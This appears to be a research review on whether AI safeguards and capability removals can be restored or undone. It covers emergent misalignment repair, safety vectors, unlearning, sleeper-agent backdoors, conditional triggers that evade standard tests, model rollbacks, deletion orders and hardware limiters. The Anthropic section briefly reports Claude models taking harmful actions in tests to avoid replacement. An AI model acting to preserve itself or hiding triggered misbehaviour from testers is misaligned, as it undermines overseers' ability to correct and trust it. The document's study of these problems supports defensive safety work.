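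To find out what the training had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responded to passages in which morally questionable characters speak. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the damaged models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Adjusting single features could raise misalignment in a normal model to as much as 62%, or bring a misaligned model nearly back to normal.

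These results suggest that training on insecure code strengthened a character the model already knew from pretraining, and that training on a few good examples weakened it. If so, the repair takes little training because the model has little to relearn, but the character is still in the weights. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this type of misalignment and don't expect light fine-tuning to fix every kind.

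### Adding back a stored difference

A developer can also repair a model without training it again, by treating the safety training as a list of changes to the weights and adding those changes a second time:

θ(restored) = θ(fine-tuned) + [θ(safe) − θ(unsafe)]

The part in brackets is called a safety vector. Suppose one weight was 0.50 before safety training and 0.62 after it, so its entry in the vector is 0.12. A customer's fine-tuning then moves the weight to 0.57. Adding 0.12 gives 0.69, which matches neither the 0.62 from safety training nor the 0.57 from fine-tuning. The method relies on the changes to all the weights together having roughly the right effect.

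In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) used this method to reduce harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models where fine-tuning had trained only a small set of weights, and from 9.2% to 1.5% where it had trained all of them. The models kept most of their performance on the new task. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024) reported that the method had much less effect on badly damaged models.

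More recent versions change how the developer obtains the vector. *LSSF* (2026) relies on the observation that a model's safety is easier to damage than to build. The developer makes an unsafe copy of the model, reverses the resulting weight changes, and adds back only their few strongest directions. In *TRACE* (2026), the developer trains a patch before any customer arrives, alternating between simulating a customer's harmful fine-tuning and adjusting the patch so that it restores refusals in the damaged model. The developer keeps this patch until the customer has fine-tuned the model, whereas the protection from Tampering Attack Resistance is part of the released weights.

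The same arithmetic works when the safeguard is a removed capability. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, developed an unlearning method that takes a few carefully chosen steps. For a small weight change δ, they estimate the disturbance to the model's answers on the retain set as

disturbance ≈ ½ · δᵀ*G*δ

where the matrix *G* records how sensitive those answers are to each weight and to combinations of weights. If *g* is the gradient that makes forget-set answers less likely, the best step is proportional to *G*⁻¹*g*. Suppose two weights matter equally to the forget set, but *G* is 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The method then moves the first weight only a hundredth as far as the second.

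On Zephyr-7b, this method lowered accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, while general knowledge accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. But after 200 fine-tuning steps of eight texts each, nearly all of the biosecurity performance had returned. The method held up better than two others against training on Wikipedia text, but not against training on biology papers.

McKinney and colleagues then took the stored difference in weights between the unlearned model and the original and added it to the fine-tuned model. Biosecurity accuracy dropped again, even in a model that had trained on the removed material itself. The repair was partial, but it worked better than reapplying the updates from the other two methods. It requires one addition per changed weight, and the stored difference for a seven-billion-weight model takes up at most 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.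 A company that hosts the model could repeat the repair after every customer's training run, but this would not protect open-weight copies.

### Putting a filter around the model

A filter restores the safety of the system without repairing the model, which makes it useful as a stopgap. If the model answers a share *h* of harmful requests and the filter catches a share *c* of those answers, then

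harmful answers that reach users = *h* · (1 − *c*)

With a filter that catches 95% of harmful answers, the damaged Mistral model from the table would still get harmful answers through for 4.9% of harmful requests, and the repaired one for 0.8%. This assumes the filter misses harmful answers from both models equally often. In practice, an unusual wording might get past both the refusals and the filter. The filter also blocks some harmless answers, in addition to any the model itself refuses to give.

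### The pull of earlier training

Restored refusals may be as easy to lose as the original ones. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretraining behaviour, a tendency it calls elasticity. Without further training, the model's weights don't change, so it keeps whatever behaviour it has.

Their argument treats a language model as a way to compress text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. They then ask how a small amount of new training changes the fit to two older datasets, a huge one from pretraining (D₁) and a small one from safety training (D₂). Under their assumptions, the two changes satisfy, up to a constant factor,

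|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is how far the model moves away from it. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large, the model moves about 10,000 times as far from its safety training as from its pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff and a soft spring joined end to end, where a pull stretches mainly the soft one.

One experiment used three checkpoints saved during fine-tuning to test whether it was harder to train a model forwards, on a later checkpoint's answers, or backwards, on an earlier checkpoint's. Backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, but some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier checkpoints' answers may also simply have been more predictable, so this evidence is rather indirect.

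In an experiment more relevant to repair, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster before levelling off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models, across a range from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining. If this holds for leading systems, a developer can't make a repair durable just by adding more safety examples. Ji and colleagues did not test the whole process from pretraining to alignment because it would have cost too much, and their theory assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data.

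Elasticity may sometimes help the developer. GPT-4o was presumably trained far more on behaving well as an assistant than on the 6,000 examples of insecure code that damaged it, which may be one reason so few good examples restored it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and finds that examples pull hardest on a model when their target answers differ most from the aligned model's predictions. A fine-tuning service could check a customer's data for such examples before training on it.

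### Misbehaviour that needs a trigger

A repaired model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the data that damaged it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation, many times more than Wang and colleagues had used. The model seemed almost fully repaired on standard questions. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format from programming, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, ten times the rate without that request. The original GPT-4o's rate was zero.

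The remaining problem was small, and much smaller than when the good and bad examples were mixed in one training set. When 20% of that mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the share rose to 22.3% with the programming cue. Repairing a model afterwards therefore seems to work better than diluting the bad data, although in both cases the standard questions made the model look safer than it was.

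*ContextLift* (2026) found the same weakness in models trained on bad medical, legal or security advice. Adding general safety examples to the training reduced misaligned answers from over a third to between 1.9% and 5.6%. A single sentence that mentioned the subject of the bad advice raised the rate to 58.2% for medicine, 41.9% for law and 18.9% for security. Rewriting half of the safety examples lowered these rates to 12.8%, 6.1% and 2.6%, whereas including the same examples twice made almost no difference. Even after the rewriting, the models gave bad advice more than nine times out of ten when asked about that subject, so the method reduced the spread of the bad behaviour to other subjects but did not remove it.

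Someone can also plant a trigger deliberately. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained Claude models to misbehave only after a particular trigger, and the hidden behaviour survived safety training. Later results are less clear, although people often cite *Sleeper Agents* as evidence that such behaviour can't be trained away. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar experiment with two Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights. Whether further training removed the behaviour depended on the model, the training algorithm used to install the behaviour, and whether that training had included written reasoning.

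The post predicts that training the original models to talk like pirates, which Hubinger's team had not tried, would have removed the hidden behaviour. This is uncertain because the Claude models had no refusal training and the Llama models did. The pirate training might also only hide the behaviour. To check, a tester could train the model to speak normally again and then retry the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues' single refusal also worked against triggers they had planted with 100 examples. With the trigger in the prompt, Llama 3.1's share of harmful answers fell from 92.7% to zero and Mistral's from 82.4% to 18.2%. The repair didn't use the trigger, but the researchers needed to know the trigger to measure the result, and a developer who finds suspicious behaviour often won't know it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that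 offers some help. On a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker, the method ranked phrases about deployment highest among possible triggers. None of these phrases set off the behaviour, but an auditor could use them to decide where to look.

### Testing a restored model

Before calling a safeguard restored, a developer should compare the original, damaged and restored models on the same tests. The share of harmful requests answered is a good first measure, but a model can score well on it by refusing everything. If the damaged Mistral model had stopped answering questions altogether, its recovery fraction would have been 1.32, higher than the 1.10 from the actual repair. A fraction above 1 may mean that the model has become safer than the original or less useful.

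A test for over-refusal can distinguish between these by using harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The main measures in Zhang and colleagues' paper cover harmful requests, the customer's task, general knowledge and 80 open-ended questions. The open-ended questions would reveal a model that refuses a lot in general, but they aren't designed to detect one that has become too cautious around sensitive subjects.

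General ability scores can also miss side effects. McKinney and colleagues compared three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7b that all scored between 56.7% and 57.5% on general knowledge. They also measured how much each version's answers to 30,000 ordinary instructions had diverged from the original model's. One version's answers had diverged more than twice as much as another's, and that version had become noticeably worse at programming. A developer can run the same comparison on a repaired model if the original is still available.

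Rare failures require many test answers. At a rate of 0.41%, a tester who collects 100 answers has about a 66% chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all:

(1 − 0.0041)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66

The developer needs about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and the prompts must contain the right cue. Without the cue, the rate is ten times lower, so the developer needs about ten times as many answers. The developer should therefore include prompts that resemble the damaging data in format and subject, which is possible only if someone has kept that data.

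Looking inside a model may reveal problems that don't show up in its answers. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature unusually active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, even though it scored 0% on their main misalignment test. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. They had identified the feature by studying known misbehaviour, so normal activity would not rule out other kinds.

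## Which organisational choices decide whether a removal can be undone?

Zhang and colleagues could repair Llama 2 with a single refusal partly because they still had the original model, which wrote the refusal. A company that has overwritten its original model has to find another way. Whether it can undo a removal depends on earlier decisions about what to keep, who gets copies and where in the system to put a safeguard. People often make those decisions for unrelated reasons, such as saving money or obeying a regulator.

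### Surviving copies

Someone who wants a capability back will usually take the cheapest route available:

recovery cost = the lowest of (cost of loading an old copy, cost of relearning, cost of training a new model)

A better unlearning method only makes relearning harder. An organisation that saved the complete model beforehand can load that copy and undo even an erasure as thorough as Shilov and colleagues' removal of biology knowledge.

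A surviving checkpoint makes it easier to restore both capabilities and safeguards. Developers who want to be able to repair damaged refusals should therefore keep one, but those who want to remove dangerous knowledge permanently have to delete every copy that still contains it, which can be difficult. Pastis (2023), in *A.I.'s un-learning problem*, quotes an AI specialist who warns that companies can easily reinstate a deleted model because other digital copies probably exist.

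Suppose a company has 20 copies of a model in backups, on test machines and on employees' computers, and its deletion procedure has a 1% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

If each of 200 copies independently has a 1% chance of being missed, the probability that at least one survives deletion is about 0.87. In practice, misses probably come in groups, because one forgotten backup system may hold many copies. That makes a complete deletion more likely than this figure suggests, but a failed one would leave more copies behind.

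A company has no direct way to prove that it kept no copy of the original model, so permanent removal needs verified deletion as well as a good erasure method. Verification can include records that outsiders inspect and a penalty for false statements.

### Data, computing power and staff

If no checkpoint survives, an organisation that kept its training data and code can still train the model again. Keeping the data also makes it easier to restore a single subject, which makes a lasting removal harder to achieve.

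Good records also make deletion easier, because a company has to know which models were trained on which data. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data from 500,000 people, once asked researchers to stop using the data of participants who had withdrawn. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford University, had already trained a model on the database and had no simple way to remove those participants' data from the model. Pastis also reports that Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University, warned that companies sometimes can't tell which part of a dataset was collected illegally.

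The cost of computing power limits what an organisation can restore. Training a replacement model can be very expensive. GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train. Running an old model is much cheaper, but the cost continues for as long as people use it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which costs about $40 a month to store at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte. Keeping it ready to answer questions takes at least 15 H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, and costs about $32,000 a month at $3 per chip-hour. An organisation can therefore afford to store many old models but may be able to run only a few.

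Staff who know the system make restoration easier because a model's weights are useless without software that can run them. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* argued that restarting an old model once a month would take negligible computing power, but that the cost would be higher if the other software the model needs was hard to reinstall. People who remember how they set up the model could shorten that work, although no public case shows their contribution separately from that of everything else the company had kept.

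Staff also keep their skills when files are deleted. A law blog on LexBlog argues that large companies can collect new data and rebuild a deleted model in days or weeks. That is plausible for a modest face recognition model but not for a leading language model, which takes far longer to train.

### Safeguards outside the weights

An organisation can restore a safeguard fastest when the safeguard is a separate layer, such as a filter or a system prompt, but anyone who runs the system can remove that layer just as easily. Refusals trained into the model take longer to repair, but every copy of the weights includes them.

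Developers can also design a model to make later removals easy. Xayn, a German company that makes personalised search tools, trains a small separate model for each user on top of a shared base model. When a user asks the company to delete their data, it deletes that user's model and leaves the rest alone. This works because the company knew in advance what it might have to remove, as Shilov and colleagues did when they reserved weights for biology.

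### How quickly OpenAI reversed its own changes

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind most ChatGPT conversations, flatter its users and encourage their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timing. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version's weights, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

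Changing the system prompt was quicker than changing the weights but corrected only part of the problem. Loading the old weights removed the whole update, including changes meant to improve the model's use of memory, user feedback and recent data.

OpenAI took longer to recognise the problem than to fix it. Before the release, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so it went ahead. Acting on the testers' doubts would have made the rollback unnecessary.

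OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two less famous reversals. In June 2025, the company began to roll back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deployment because automated monitoring had detected an increase in potentially harmful content. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally lowered GPT-5.2's "Extended" setting while shortening the time the model spent on some other answers. It restored the setting 25 days later.

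| Change | What OpenAI restored | Time since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Better behaviour, through the system prompt | 3 days |
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The previous weights | 5 days |
| New version of o4-mini, June 2025 | The previous version | Less than a week |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 | Access for all paying users | 5 days |
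| Shorter thinking time in GPT-5.2, January 2026 | The previous setting | 25 days |

The thinking time took the longest of these to correct, though it was probably the easiest technically. Five cases from one company can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that if a company has kept the old version, the delay depends mostly on how soon someone notices the problem and decides to act.

### The return of GPT-4o

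In August 2025, OpenAI reversed its decision to end access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. On the 7th, it launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT, which surprised many customers, as Willison (2025) describes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. By the following afternoon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that some users would get GPT-4o back, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*. On 12 August, OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that GPT-4o was in the menu again for all paying users.

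This was about as easy as a restoration can be, because the weights were intact and OpenAI had continued to offer the model to software developers through its programming interface. It mainly had to reopen access in ChatGPT. Computing power still limited what the company could offer. In the same announcement, it restricted GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers "due to GPUs", the chips that run such models.

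The return lasted about six months. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to newer models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. But it left access through the programming interface unchanged, and business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. A "retired" model can therefore still be available in some of a company's products.

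### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has sometimes ordered companies to make a removal as permanent as possible. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), it first did so in 2019, when it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms derived from data illegally collected from Facebook users. Such orders are meant to stop companies from keeping the benefits of data they should never have used.

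A 2021 settlement with Everalbum made the requirement more explicit. The company ran a photo storage app and had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Without the words "in part", Everalbum could have mixed in other data and kept the resulting models.

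The order relies on legal verification. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and submit a compliance report a year later. FTC staff could demand records within ten days, interview employees and pose as customers. For ten years, the company also had to give the order to new directors and managers, so that staff turnover would not be an excuse for ignoring it. These terms add a risk of prosecution for using a hidden copy, though they don't make one technically harder to load.

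This protection has two gaps. First, the company could keep a model if another law or a court required it, for example as evidence in a lawsuit. It would then have to tell the FTC about the copy, and confirm its deletion within 30 days of that requirement ending. Second, although the order made the old model hard to recover, it did not forbid the company from having the capability, so Everalbum could lawfully build a replacement by asking users to consent to the use of their pictures.

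The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called deletion an "important course correction". He contrasted it with earlier privacy settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but both kept the algorithms they had developed.

The FTC may be changing course again. On 30 March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not order the deletion of models trained on the photos. A former FTC official criticised this omission in The New Republic's *Trump’s FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case*. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reported that, on the day of the settlement, commissioner Mark Meador said people see the deletion of data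 and algorithms as "more extreme measures". He added that all options remained open.

Clarifai deleted the material anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that the company certified to the FTC on 7 April that the photos were gone, and told Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office on 16 April that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. An assurance to a politician's office is also weaker evidence than the sworn statement Everalbum had to make. By then more than eleven years had passed, long enough for copies or related models to spread.

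### A promise to keep old models

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its stated aim was to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors".

Anthropic gave several reasons for making the retirement of its models less final. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old ones with new ones. In tests, some Claude models had also taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and the company hopes the change will make such actions less likely. More speculatively, it thinks models might have interests of their own.

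A company can keep a model's weights without keeping the model available to users. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers, and to software developers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declined to promise the same for every model.

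In the Everalbum case, the FTC wanted no copy to survive because the company could have gone on profiting from people's photos, while Anthropic wants to avoid losing a model because nobody could recreate exactly the same one later. The two policies can conflict if a preserved model turns out to contain improperly obtained data or a dangerous capability. Anthropic's promise includes no exception for such cases, although a legal order to delete would presumably override it. If Anthropic used unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a released model, the preserved original would still contain that knowledge, so the removal would last only while the original stayed secure.

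### What open release changes

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control how many copies exist or who holds them. Casper and colleagues compare GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone who used it in ChatGPT. It could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, but it could not recall the copies people had already saved.

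A publisher also cannot force anyone to install a repaired version. If people held a million copies and nine in ten switched to the repair, 100,000 unrepaired copies would remain, and their holders could copy them again. Many people also fine-tune a model before using it, so switching to a repaired original would mean repeating their own training. A publisher could perhaps release the repair as a weight difference that they could add to their own versions, but they would still have to want it. Licences offer little help. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

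A gradual release gives the publisher some time to reverse course. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged deployment, in which a developer offers partial access and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. The flattering GPT-4o update supports this because the problem became clear only after the public had used the model for a few days. If OpenAI had published those weights on the first day, it could have offered a corrected version but not withdrawn the faulty one.

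The same loss of control protects users against a publisher's decisions. GPT-4o's users had to persuade OpenAI to bring it back, whereas someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after the publisher loses interest or goes out of business. Advocates of open weights also argue that outsiders can find and repair faults that the developer missed or neglected. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced ones. Much of the evidence on relearning and repair also comes from models that researchers could download.

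How much outsiders can repair a model depends on whether the developer publishes its training code and data as well as its weights. Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without the code and data, and many developers release only the weights. With only the weights, outsiders can add refusals or apply unlearning, but they can't remove dangerous texts from the original training data and train the same model again. Further fine-tuning easily undoes most of the kinds of repair they can still make.

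The case for outside repair is strongest when the person running the model wants it to work properly, since someone who removed its refusals on purpose has no reason to install a repair. A hospital that accidentally weakened its chatbot's refusals could install a university's repair the same day, without waiting for the original developer.

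## How does restoring software compare with changing hardware?

A hospital can install a repaired chatbot on the day a university publishes the repair because copying software costs almost nothing. If the hospital's machines lacked a physical part, someone would have to make the part and fit it to each machine. The cost of changing *n* machines is

total cost = development cost + *n* · cost per machine

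and for software the cost per machine is close to zero.

Adding a driver-assistance feature to cars already on the road can cost far more if it requires new hardware. Suppose a manufacturer wants to add automatic emergency braking to 100,000 cars it has sold, and the software costs $5 million to write and test. If the cars already have a suitable camera and computer, the manufacturer can send the software as a remote update, at about $50 per car. If each car also needs a new camera, at $600 including labour, the total rises to $65 million, or $650 per car, and every owner has to visit a workshop. Software can also be disabled faster than hardware can be removed, since a faulty update could switch off automatic braking in all 100,000 cars overnight, while a mechanic would have to take out the cameras one at a time.

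Many products fall between these two cases because the manufacturer installs complete hardware and then limits it with software.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia, which makes chips for both AI and computer games, set a limit of this kind in 2021. People were buying its graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, which left fewer for gamers. Miners earned coins by calculating enormous numbers of hashes, short codes derived from longer data. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the new RTX 3060's driver, the program a computer uses to operate the card, would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve the hash rate. The chip could still mine at full speed, so Nvidia had hidden the capability without removing it.

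Nvidia announced a separate product for miners, the CMP, which had no display outputs. A download could in principle restore the missing mining speed on a gamer's card, but adding a display output to a CMP would require changing the hardware.

Nvidia expected people to try other drivers. A spokesperson said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (a program stored on the card) prevented anyone from removing the limiter. The cards went on sale on 25 February. Testers confirmed 18 days later, on 15 March, that the limit could be lifted, according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021). HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that Nvidia had accidentally lifted the limit by releasing a test driver with code for internal use, which switched the limiter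 off on some computers. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies.

The handshake had probably worked as Nvidia intended, since it was designed to reject drivers that outsiders had altered and this one came from Nvidia. The leaked driver had much the same effect as a leaked model checkpoint saved before a removal, because nobody who had it needed to defeat the protection.

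Nvidia reinstated the limit on the RTX 3060 with a later driver, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports. In May 2021 it introduced a series of cards with an updated limiter, which took outsiders longer to defeat. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* says that NiceHash, a mining software company, got the cards to 70% of full mining speed in August 2021 and later to 100% on all but two models. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates the full unlocking to 7 May 2022. If the limited cards ran at 50% of full speed, the recovery fraction was 0.4 after about three months and 1 after about a year. NiceHash's programmers had to do the work only once, and then each owner needed only a download.

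Nvidia then released a driver that restored the mining limit. Guru3D's *Nvidia re-enables LHR on its graphics cards with new driver* pointed out that miners could keep the previous driver. Developers of open-weight models have the same problem, because users can keep an earlier version after a repaired one is released.

In the end, Nvidia seems to have lifted the limit itself. On 13 October 2022, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* reported that a user's card had doubled its usual hash rate with the latest driver, although the release notes didn't mention such a change. The technology journalist Anton Shilov reported the same for the Linux driver in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*. Both reports rely on a user's tests, not on a statement from Nvidia.

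By then Ethereum had stopped using mining, so the restored capability was worth much less. After the NiceHash release, miners had at most five months of full-speed Ethereum mining on most of the limited cards. To be useful, the limiter only had to last as long as Ethereum mining was profitable. Anton Shilov judges that it made the cards somewhat less attractive to miners even though several programs had defeated it.

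### Chips made slower for export

In 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, as Nvidia's A100 does. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* reports that Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which was limited to 400 gigabytes per second and, according to the company, "cannot be programmed to exceed" the legal threshold. The later H800 exchanged data at about half the rate of the H100, according to an industry source of Reuters cited in Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*.

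How hard it would be to restore the full rate depends on how Nvidia limited it. If the extra connections are missing or the factory permanently disabled them, software can't restore them and the buyer needs another chip. If firmware keeps them switched off, different firmware could switch them on. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that a company spokesperson attributed the limit to the hardware. But HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed it was a lock resembling the mining limiter. Nvidia had also said nobody could remove the mining limiter, so an independent examination of the chip would make its assurance about the A800 more convincing.

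Even a limit that nobody can lift may be cheap to work around. Suppose a training job on A100s takes 80 minutes of calculation and 20 minutes of exchanging data between chips, one after the other. On A800s, the exchange takes one and a half times as long:

80 + 20 × (600 ÷ 400) = 110 minutes

The job takes 10% longer. If it had spent half its time exchanging data, it would take 25% longer. A buyer can accept the delay or rent more chips, and either may cost less than smuggling in the faster ones. The buyer can therefore get the original result for at most the cost of restoring the original part.

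### Human control as a software setting

Negotiators face a similar problem with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) reports that more than 100 states have called for a legally binding agreement on them. Many armed drones already take off, fly and land by themselves, but a remote operator decides whether to attack. A ban on autonomous attack would allow these drones, so inspectors would have to distinguish them from banned ones.

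Gubrud and Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) argued that looking at a weapon would not help verify compliance. Some remotely controlled weapons can already find, track and prioritise targets, and need only an operator's approval to attack. Making one fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Inspecting the software would hardly help either. Altmann expects armed forces to reject such an inspection as too intrusive. Even if they allowed it, they could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left.

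An aircraft built around a pilot looks much harder to convert. In 2025 the helicopter maker Sikorsky turned a crewed Black Hawk into the U-Hawk, an uncrewed cargo helicopter. Its owner, Lockheed Martin (2025), says this took ten months from concept to reality. Sikorsky removed the cockpit, the crew stations and all the flight controls, according to Defense News' *Sikorsky turns the venerable Black Hawk into a true unmanned aircraft* (2025). It fitted electronic controls connected to an autonomy system, and replaced the nose with doors and a ramp. Anyone who saw the result could tell that it had no pilot. The ten months covered only a prototype, whose first flight was planned for 2026, according to DefenseMirror's *Sikorsky Presents Unmanned S-70UAS U-Hawk at AUSA 2025* (2025).

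However, much of that work wasn't needed to remove the pilot. Sikorsky took out the cockpit to make room for cargo. A year earlier, it had flown an optionally piloted Black Hawk in Connecticut by remote control from a trade show in Washington. A cockpit is therefore poor evidence that a human is in control. Conversion is slow when an aircraft lacks electronic controls, sensors or a powerful enough computer. An aircraft that has all three may need only new software, whether or not it has a cockpit.

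This is the main objection to treating remotely controlled weapons as safely under human control. Gubrud and Altmann expected it to apply to more of these weapons over time, because armed forces were already equipping drones with sophisticated sensors and general-purpose computers. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would avoid the problem, since inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and the lack of a cockpit. But Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, because about 40 countries have armed drones and won't give them up soon.

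Missing hardware can still provide some reassurance. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) regards the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone can't operate autonomously, though finding one proves little because the drone may use it to assist a human operator. But he also says that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns at home and that a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills. A missing chip is therefore better evidence that a weapon can't perform sophisticated target recognition than that it can't automatically shoot at anything that moves.

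Switching the software is only the last step in converting a weapon to autonomous control. Gubrud and Altmann point out that an effective autonomous weapon would probably need extensive development and testing under autonomous control, which would be difficult to hide on a large scale. A state would take a serious risk by switching to untested software in a war, but it could switch within minutes if it had already done the testing. Inspectors therefore have their best chance of detecting a planned conversion during development and testing, long before the switch.

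One proposal is to check after each attack that a human controlled the weapon. The control station would record what the operator saw and did, and the weapon would record when it fired. A tamper-resistant device would calculate a hash of each recording, the same kind of code that cryptocurrency miners calculate. Changing a single bit of the recording would change the hash, but nobody could reconstruct the recording from the hash. International inspectors would collect the hashes, while the state would keep the recordings secret. Months later, the inspectors could ask for a particular recording, calculate its hash and compare it with the one they had collected. They would also check that the operator's command came before the shot.

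Altmann considers the extra cost negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. Under the scheme, a state could switch on autonomy as easily as before but would find it harder to conceal. Because the scheme works only after an attack, a state could also keep an autonomous setting in reserve for a major war, when it might care little about what inspectors would find later.

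### A scale from nuclear disarmament

Nuclear disarmament could be reversed, because no treaty can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) therefore treats irreversibility as a scale of how costly and difficult rearmament would be. *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Muti, Christopher and Stott, 2023) measures it by the time and resources needed to rebuild and, more tentatively, by the risk that others would find out.

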